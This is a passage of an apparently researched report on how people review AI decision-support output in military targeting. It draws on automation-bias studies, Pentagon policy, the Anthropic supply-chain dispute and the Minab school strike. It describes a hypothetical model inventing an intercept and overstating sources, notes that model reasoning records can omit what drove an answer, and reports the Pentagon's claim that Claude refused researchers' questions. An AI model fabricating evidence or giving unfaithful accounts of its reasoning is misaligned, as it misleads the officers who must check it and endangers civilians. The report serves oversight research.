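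Participants deferred to the machine less readily when they had first identified civilians, which suggests that they took the task seriously. Still, Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task bears no resemblance to real target identification, and they tested students and members of the public. But the task does resemble the position of an officer who has to judge claim 1 with only a vague report about drone parts and the model's confidently worded sentence about a workshop.

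### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and people had evidence they could check it against. Those with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so even the most knowledgeable group probably included few real experts.

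In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Everyone learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, and then had 10 or 7 seconds for each image. They gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer. The results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the image was enough to answer correctly.

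| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice from the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, counting only rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The published rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The last row is therefore a better guide to what people do when the machine is wrong. It still leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, because they had no answer to change.

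The rejection rates are harder to interpret because they count everyone who did not switch after right advice, apparently including people who had already given the right answer. If about half the advice was right, as the design implies, the cadets "rejected" right advice almost nine times out of ten, which makes sense only if most of them already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups, but they acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The 44 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that future officers reject nearly half of a machine's good advice.

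The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets were much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But the civilian data date from 2022, and no adjustment can show how those civilians would have reacted in 2025, after many people had seen chatbots make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had changed little by then. They suggest West Point's training as a possible explanation for the cadets' results.

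The adviser's description also influenced the cadets, who changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told it had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is the right one if such descriptions are honest. But the researchers assigned the descriptions without regard to whether the advice was right, and an officer who hears that a supplier has tested its software thoroughly may learn just as little about whether its advice on a particular case is right.

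### When soldiers ignore the machine

The Australian Army's research centre published a test in which labels like those that vision software generates made almost no difference to trainee officers' decisions to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked the trainees to act as gunners protecting a patrol. In each 20-second video clip, a person appeared and produced an object, such as a rifle or a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. In August 2024, 54 trainees watched clear clips. The labels had no effect, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and repeated the test with 27 other trainees.

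The labels had no significant effect in the second round either. With the blurred clips, the share of correct decisions was slightly higher under wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than under correct ones (69.4 per cent), a difference that could be chance. The object mattered far more. In the study's model, a trainee who saw a uniformed man in a clear clip with a wrong label would decide correctly 94 per cent of the time if the man produced a rifle, but only 32 per cent if he produced an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve these decisions, although software that recognised the camera should have been useful.

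Half the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake. They also had plenty of time to examine the clips themselves. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect, but its results are consistent with Holbrook's. People who can see the object and have seen the software make a mistake trust their own judgment over the software's label, even when the label is correct.

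Experienced operators may not notice how reliable their software is. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021), 22 US Army drone operators completed an hour-long simulated mission with software that spotted armoured vehicles. The software was 90 per cent accurate for half of them and 70 per cent accurate for the rest. Two standard questionnaires showed no difference in how much the groups trusted it, although those with the better software were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure. Groups of 11 are too small to prove much. But if operators barely notice a threefold difference in false alarms over an hour, a staff is unlikely to notice that an update has made a model slightly worse at quoting informants.

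A person can also distrust a machine's judgement but accept its facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, one participant called the AI "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This matters for targeting because a target file consists mostly of intelligence.

### Doctors who checked a language model's answers

In the military experiments, the machine's advice was a word or two, such as "enemy". None of the experiments tested a written argument with sources from a language model. The closest evidence on such arguments comes from medicine.

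In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with up to five passages from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

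In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these, or 65 per cent. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no support for the model in the cited passages, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one passage supported the model.

These last figures are small, and the researchers did not choose which wrong answers came with plausible passages, so those questions may have been more confusing anyway. But the pattern helps explain why source links help reviewers only modestly. A link exposes an error if the passage clearly fails to support the claim, but a passage on the right subject can make the error more persuasive than no passage at all. For example, an officer who opens the survey behind claim 3 may become more confident that nobody lives nearby.

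Other medical studies give widely different rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experiment did not involve a language model, but staff who have used Maven for months without seeing it fail may trust it in a similar way.

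In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they reported less trust in them. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists mostly kept to their own opinions instead of relying on AI advice. So there is no single rate of automation bias to use in a calculation about targeting. The rate seems to depend on how well people can judge the matter for themselves, what they have seen the machine do before and, if Chanda and colleagues are right, how good the evidence looks.

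A targeting officer is probably worse off than the doctors on the first of these points. A dermatologist knows something about rashes before seeing the model's answer, and Chanda's doctors were right 71 per cent of the time unaided. An officer has usually never seen the building, so they may have no first opinion to defend. Checking a file with 20 claims is also more work than checking five short passages in which the software has already highlighted the relevant sentences.

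Other differences favour the officer. The doctors had to pick an answer, whereas an officer can send the file back or ask for another flight. Officers also know that people will die if they are wrong, which wasn't true for the doctors. That might make officers more careful, though the crew of the Vincennes knew it and still shot down an airliner. The rates from these trials therefore shouldn't go into an estimate for targeting. The pattern probably does transfer, because nothing about military work makes it easier to notice that an on-topic source is inadequate.

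### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers who catch some bad files will also reject some good ones. The error rate after review is

final error = machine error × share missed + correct outputs × share wrongly rejected

Suppose that 5 per cent of target files contain a material error, and that reviewers miss half of these and wrongly reject 3 per cent of the sound files. The numbers are invented. Then

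0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0535

The final error rate is 5.35 per cent, slightly worse than the 5 per cent without review. These reviewers seldom reject a sound file, but sound files outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1, so in 1,000 files they prevent 25 strikes that should not happen and about 28 that should.

This does not settle whether to have reviewers, because the formula counts a strike on the clinic's neighbour and a missed drone workshop as one error each. If a wrong strike is k times as bad as a missed one, review does more good than harm when

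k > (sound files × share wrongly rejected) / (faulty files × share caught) = 28.5 / 25 = 1.14

Almost everyone would say that killing a clinic's patients is more than 1.14 times as bad as leaving a workshop standing. The staff can also strike the workshop next week, once a new image has confirmed what it is. The harms are closer for dynamic targets, because a launcher that escapes may fire on a town.

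The threshold rises as models improve. If 1 per cent of files were faulty and reviewers performed the same, k would have to exceed 5.9. But their performance might change with the model. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A better model could therefore produce fewer faulty files while reviewers let through a larger share of them.

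The total can also rank reviewers in the wrong order. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read the full article caught more errors than people who read a model's explanation, but they also rejected about 9 per cent of the right answers, compared with about 2 per cent for the explanation group. The table applies both groups' rates to 1,000 target files, of which 50 are faulty. It assumes the rates would hold when only 5 per cent of cases are faulty, compared with 30 per cent in the experiment.

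| Review | Faulty files approved | Sound files rejected | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Invented reviewers above | 25 | about 28 | 5.35% |
| Rates of people who read the full article | about 13 | about 87 | about 10% |
| Rates of people who read the explanation | about 30 | about 18 | about 4.8% |

People who read explanations have the lowest final error rate in the table, and people who read the article have the highest, twice the rate with no review. But the article readers would approve less than half as many faulty files as the explanation readers. A commander who wanted to avoid wrong strikes would choose the article readers and accept the extra rejections. A headquarters that penalised refusals would push its reviewers toward approving more files.

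### Judging before seeing the advice

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that similar measures reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals.

Committing to an answer before seeing advice doesn't guarantee that people will stand by it. Holbrook's participants, the cadets and Chanda's doctors all answered first, and most of Holbrook's participants still deferred to the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the model as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better in both arrangements than with conventional resources, but doctors using the model did not automatically beat the model alone.

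Asking reviewers for their judgment before they see the file's answer is still useful because it shows what they thought on the evidence alone. For claim 3, staff could show the reviewer a recent image, ask whether anyone seems to live or work nearby, and only then reveal the file's answer. If the two answers differ, staff have a reason to look again. This takes time, so busy staff would have to reserve it for the claims on which the strike depends.

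The reviewer's opinion must also be kept out of the model's prompt. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the risk that a model's later output will include a doctor's diagnosis as though the model had reached it independently. An officer could likewise mistake a model's repetition of their own view for a second opinion.

### Planted errors and training

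A staff that plants false claims to test a second model can use the same claims to test its human reviewers. If the reviewers catch 50 out of 100, their long-run catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent, provided that real errors are about as hard to find. The staff should also count how many sound claims the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every false claim.

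Planted errors might make reviewers more alert, but this is less certain. Lyell and Coiera found that people relied too much on software that rarely failed, which suggests that planted errors could help. But the Australian trainees stopped trusting correct labels after seeing a wrong one, so too many planted errors could lead reviewers to reject sound files. Planting errors in practice files is safer, because a fictitious target in the live queue could lead to a real strike.

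General education about AI may not be enough to protect people from its mistakes. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made clinicians less accurate even though the clinicians had been trained in AI literacy. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none, so a short course could conceivably make matters worse. Practice with actual mistakes seems more promising. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course in which medical students hear a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then work with a chatbot. A version for targeting staffs could include an invented intercept, an overstated informant's report and an outdated survey, because a reviewer who has learned to catch one of these may still miss the others.

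### Changes to the screen

Software can also prompt reviewers as they work. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with doctors, combines a reminder of the model's usual accuracy with a colour that shows the model's confidence in each case. Like any confidence signal, the colour would probably not alert the reviewer to a claim that the model had copied faithfully from an outdated survey.

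Explanations also have a poor record of helping people catch the machine's errors. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently.

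Chanda and colleagues propose such designs but have not yet tested them. The software could warn the reader when its search found little, indicate whether a passage proves the answer or only concerns the same subject, and require an explicit check before anyone changes an answer. For claim 1, it could prompt the officer to mark the words in the informant's report that describe the building as a workshop. The report contains no such words, and an officer who has to look for them is more likely to notice that they are missing.

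## Who has the authority to refuse a recommendation

An officer who searches the informant's report and finds no mention of a workshop has caught the error in claim 1. What happens to the building then depends on what the officer is allowed to do about the error.

### Four powers over a target

A reviewer may be able to ask for more evidence, such as a daylight flight over the building next door. Somebody can delay the strike until it arrives, and somebody can remove the building from the target list. Somebody can also switch off the software, or at least the function that invented the intercept, to stop it writing more files.

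Each power is little use without the others. Requesting a 40-minute flight doesn't help if the strike goes ahead in 20 minutes, and a delay without new evidence only postpones the same decision. Removing a target corrects one file, but the software may have made the same mistake in others. Switching the software off prevents new mistakes but leaves the old ones in files already waiting for approval.

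The table shows who seems to hold each power in the US military, judging by press and think-tank accounts of how targeting works.

| Power | Who can use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | Anyone who reviews the file | Somebody else usually controls the drones |
| Delay the strike | The commander, on the staff's advice | The target may move, or the plan may set a fixed hour |
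| Remove the target | The commander | Advisers who object have to persuade the commander |
| Switch the software off | Senior Pentagon officials | Other software depends on it |

Commanders are responsible for keeping civilian casualties as low as feasible, and military lawyers called judge advocates advise them, CNN's Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. An analyst ranks below both but can act earlier. An analyst who corrects a vision model's label from "launcher" to "water tanker" may rule out the vehicle as a target before a lawyer or commander hears of it.

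Switching off a language model has been slow. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department announced in October, about seven months later, that it had stopped using them. The order came from a contract dispute, not from factual errors by the models, so officials may have seen no need to hurry. Still, an officer who loses confidence in a model mid-campaign can ignore its summaries but probably can't have it replaced overnight.

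In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should, according to War on the Rocks. The policy adviser can therefore oppose a strike without arguing that it is illegal. They might object, for example, that bombing a building beside a clinic would turn the town against the coalition. But both advisers start from the target file, which can mislead them if it leaves out the clinic. A good adviser in either post would ask how old the survey was, but they could answer their assigned question without asking.

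### Why people may not use the powers they have

Rank is the most obvious obstacle to refusing a recommendation. If a captain doubts a target that a general wants, the captain has to tell the general, or someone whose promotion depends on the general.

Even senior commanders can be overruled when they object. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked them about cutting a programme that placed civilian-harm specialists in their headquarters. Nine chose to keep it running with 65 per cent fewer staff, the smallest cut offered, and the leaders of two commands declined all the options, but Hegseth cut it much further, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The officials who described this spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The exchange was about staffing, but an officer deciding whether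 to challenge a strike would probably notice that the commanders were overruled.

If a headquarters sets a quota of 100 targets a day, a reviewer who rejects one has to find another. The replacement will often have weaker evidence behind it, because the staff will have sent up its best cases first. Anonymous Israeli sources described this kind of pressure in Gaza. A number that commanders celebrate could have a similar effect without a formal quota. Lyngaas reports that General Erik Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, has said the command built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

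The burden of justifying a refusal also matters. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 imposes a heavy one, although it covers approvals for counter-drone equipment, not strikes. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule has a good reason, since soldiers who wait months for a permit have no protection from drones in the meantime, but it would do more harm in a targeting staff.

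Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal costs a reviewer two hours of writing and explaining, while an approval costs nothing. Blame for a wrong strike would cost the reviewer the equivalent of 400 hours, but investigators trace only one wrong strike in 50 back to the person who approved the file. If p is the chance that the file contains a material error, the average cost to the reviewer of approving it is

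p × 400 / 50 = 8p hours

A reviewer who thought only of these consequences would refuse a recommendation when 8p is more than 2, meaning that p, the chance of a material error, is above 25 per cent. A commander who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed one would want a refusal when 9p is more than 1 − p, meaning that p is above 10 per cent. When the chance of a material error is between 10 and 25 per cent, the reviewer would therefore approve files that the commander would want refused.

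Most officers have consciences, which the calculation leaves out, but the extra paperwork for refusals still pushes them towards approval. A headquarters could require the same two hours of explanation for approvals. Paperwork would then no longer favour approval, but reviewers would have a personal reason to refuse over the slightest doubt, so the headquarters would also have to count the well-founded files they reject.

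### The cuts to civilian-harm teams

Some of the specialists whose programme Hegseth cut had the job of raising such doubts. They tried to work out how people lived in a combat zone, which could help a staff learn that a clinic had opened. Defense One reports that they sometimes acted as a "red team" and pushed back on strikes. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm described red teaming as an independent function that helps to avoid misidentifying targets, according to an evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog. An objection is weaker than a veto, but a commander who hears one at least has to answer it.

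The programme's staff fell by nearly 90 per cent, from a little under 200 people before the cuts to about two dozen, some part-time, when the Iran war began. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), senators put the reduction at the combatant commands at more than 90 per cent. They add that the Pentagon closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and took specialists off the teams that develop targets. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and collected data, shrank to nine people, according to The Intercept (2026).

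Admiral Cooper confirmed to the Senate that Central Command's team for reducing civilian deaths had gone from 10 people to one, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut*. He said the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties. Defense One gives the team's original number as 16 and adds that the command considered nine the minimum. The two accounts may be counting different things, such as posts and people. The command also refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, according to a ProPublica report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Killed Civilian Protection Program, Leading to Killing Civilians*. So more than one person may have been doing this work when the bombing began, though the dedicated team was nearly gone.

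If each file takes an hour, ten people working 12-hour days could review 1,000 planned targets in less than nine days, while one person would need 12 weeks. On the first day of the war, even ten people would have had only about seven minutes per target, so the cuts probably did the most damage during the months of planning. Democratic senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

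Hegseth regarded the programme as a distraction from lethality, and the Army's acting secretary called it redundant. They were right that lawyers, analysts and commanders already had a duty to protect civilians. But Central Command warned at the time that cuts would make factual errors more likely, citing "an increased risk of target misidentification". Kurilla, who takes credit for the system that can strike 1,000 targets a day, was among the officers who appealed to Hegseth to keep the programme.

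The inspector general's report, dated 13 May 2026, examined how far the Pentagon had carried out the 11 objectives of the 2022 plan. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven and partly completed four. It had fully completed none by the deadline at the end of September 2025. After officials proposed major changes in February 2025, the department ended funding for a shared system for recording civilian harm, and the Army stopped funding its red-team instructors. The report concludes that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

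Slow hiring and weak guidance from the steering committee had already delayed the plan before the cuts. One unfinished action, which bears on claim 1, required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence doctrine use for levels of certainty. The inspectors judged that the Joint Staff's work did not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disagreed and asked them to delete that finding. Without shared terms, an analyst may write "may have" to mean one chance in five and an officer may read it as four in five, even when the model copies the words correctly.

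The Pentagon's under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, said reviews were under way and rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. But in April he had proposed to Hegseth that the programme restart with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size, and that every regional command rebuild its team. Defense One reported in August that a partial revival could come soon.

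### What Pentagon policy requires

The Pentagon's position is that a human makes every lethal decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, adding that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. This matches most of what is publicly known about who approved strikes in the Iran campaign, but it doesn't establish whether the human could have found a false claim. An officer who approved the sample file would have made the decision and would be responsible for it, even without knowing that there was a clinic next door.

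The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas points out that the directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. Even when a weapon's design allows judgement, commanders and operators may not have the time or evidence to exercise it.

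Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that the directive covers only weapons and so leaves out AI decision-support systems such as Maven. They blame the gap on a mistaken assumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it only shapes a decision and doesn't carry it out. In their view, the software has already narrowed the choice by the time a human sees it.

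They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The software would keep logs and readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

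These changes would make it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong and who was responsible. They would help with claim 3 before the strike only if the named person could also order a flight and hold the strike until the pictures came back. A duty to review "carefully" is hard to enforce unless the staff measures how many errors its reviewers catch. Readable reasoning is a weak safeguard because models often leave out what influenced their answers.

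The Pentagon plans to use much more of this software. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which Davidovic cites, calls for agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Much of that work is decision support, which the directive does not cover.

The directive may change. On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping up with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had requested $55 billion for these weapons in 2027, up from $225 million. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and missile interceptors in space. Rules written for those machines could still leave Maven uncovered.

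At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that approval by a human may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), dealt with the human rights and humanitarian effects of military AI. A week later, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, described a letter in which Democratic lawmakers told defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. The lawmakers feared that this may have led to faulty operations.

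### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a military does with its model. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted these restrictions earlier, but when the two sides renegotiated the contract it demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, according to CSIS. Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, which allowed him to exclude it from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the department.

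The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the exclusion puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

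The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under one law, because that law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and does not cover a supplier that enforces its contract in good faith. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, two to one. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the law's sense, when it trains restrictions into the model, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

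Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

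Neither outcome would improve the check on the sample file. Anthropic's restriction allows software that drafts a file for a human to approve, because such software is not a fully autonomous weapon. An officer who approved the file in five seconds would satisfy the restriction just as well as one who spent an hour opening its sources. The restriction does keep a human in the process, which any human check requires. But if Claude refused a task under these terms, it would be because the task fell into a forbidden category, regardless of the clinic next door.

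OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have also agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. CSIS reports these agreements but does not describe their terms on human approval. A clause that only required approval would have the same weakness as Anthropic's restriction. To help a reviewer, a contract would have to specify what the software shows, such as the exact passage behind each claim, the date someone last saw the place, and a record of what the software searched.

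A supplier might hesitate to insist on such terms after the September ruling. The former officials warned that any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could now lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. As the buyer, the Pentagon doesn't face that risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose purchasing standards that would require suppliers to provide faithful, readable records of a model's reasoning and to declare where they can't explain it. The Pentagon could also use these standards to require sources and dates.

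## What happened in Iran, Gaza and Somalia

Showing the date of a piece of intelligence helps only if someone acts on it. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior American commanders had warnings that their intelligence on some Iranian targets was severely out of date. They approved the strikes anyway, and on 28 February 2026 one strike hit an elementary school in Minab.

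As of 27 November, the Pentagon had not disclosed the conclusions of its inquiry into the strike, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). The investigating officer submitted a report in April, and every account of its contents since then has come from anonymous sources. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The satellite pictures are public, so the history of the building is more certain than what happened inside the headquarters.

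### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep its entry up to date, as The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains. The entry for the Minab site described it as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. That description was once fair, since satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the Guard's base in a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

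The school later got separate entrances and a wall around it. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images dates the wall to 2015 and the entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, while the Los Angeles Times dates the end of the work to 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

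In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, and the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

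As the war approached, the site went into Maven under its old label, along with the other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, according to The New York Times (2026). After negotiations with Iran collapsed, the staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg. The site went through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military label stayed high throughout.

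The missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Teachers were phoning parents to collect their children. ABC Color counts 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157, and some other totals are higher. Speaking to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Cooper linked the explosion to an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

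### Which check would have caught the error

The table sets each step beside the three checks from the sample target file.

| Step | What happened | Check that would have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | The database listed a Revolutionary Guard naval facility | None was needed while the building belonged to the base |
| Walls, by about 2017 | The school had its own walls and entrances, but the label stayed the same | Against the world: a current satellite image or a web search |
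| Analyst's note, 2019 | An analyst recorded the changes in a tool with no link to the database | For omissions: a search of the other intelligence tools |
| Later reviews | Analysts looked at the building again and left the label alone | Against the world |
| Entry into Maven | Maven took in the old label and recommended the site for the first day | Against the world, or for omissions |
| Final review | Commanders overrode warnings about old data | Against the world, as the warnings advised |
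| Strike | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds | Against the world: a live view of the school, if one was available |

The last column does not include the check against the source. In any year from 2017 onwards, a reviewer who compared the label in Maven with the one in the DIA database would have found that they matched. In this respect the school resembles the clinic in claim 3.

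However, a reviewer's chance of catching the error depends on whether the source is taken to be the database entry or the image itself. According to The Decoder, which cites the New York Times, the military used seven-year-old imagery. That dates it to about 2019, when the walls were up and the play markings were on the ground. Unless the image was too coarse to show them, a reviewer who opened it had a chance to see that the label was wrong. The age of the imagery, which is usually blamed for the strike, may therefore not have kept a reviewer from catching the error.

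According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people are supposed to look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Reviewers have to become suspicious before they request the comparison, and a reviewer who sees only a confident label and a current picture of some buildings has little reason to be. Comparing images for every planned target would avoid this problem.

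Even a web search might have identified the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. Searching for five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or about 12 hours each for seven people. A search that found a primary school should have stopped the strike, though one that found nothing would prove little, because many military sites aren't listed in business directories.

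The analyst's note was harder to find, because a reviewer would have had to know that the other tool existed, have permission to use it, and think to search it for this building. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. Connecting them would help far more than reminding reviewers to be thorough, because software could then show the note automatically to anyone who opened the file.

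The Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts that prompted users to verify old intelligence again, The New Arab reports, citing CNN. Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts may have appeared on so many targets that users stopped taking them seriously, which would help explain the decision to bypass them but not justify it. If hundreds of entries were years out of date, the staff had only a few days to recheck them.

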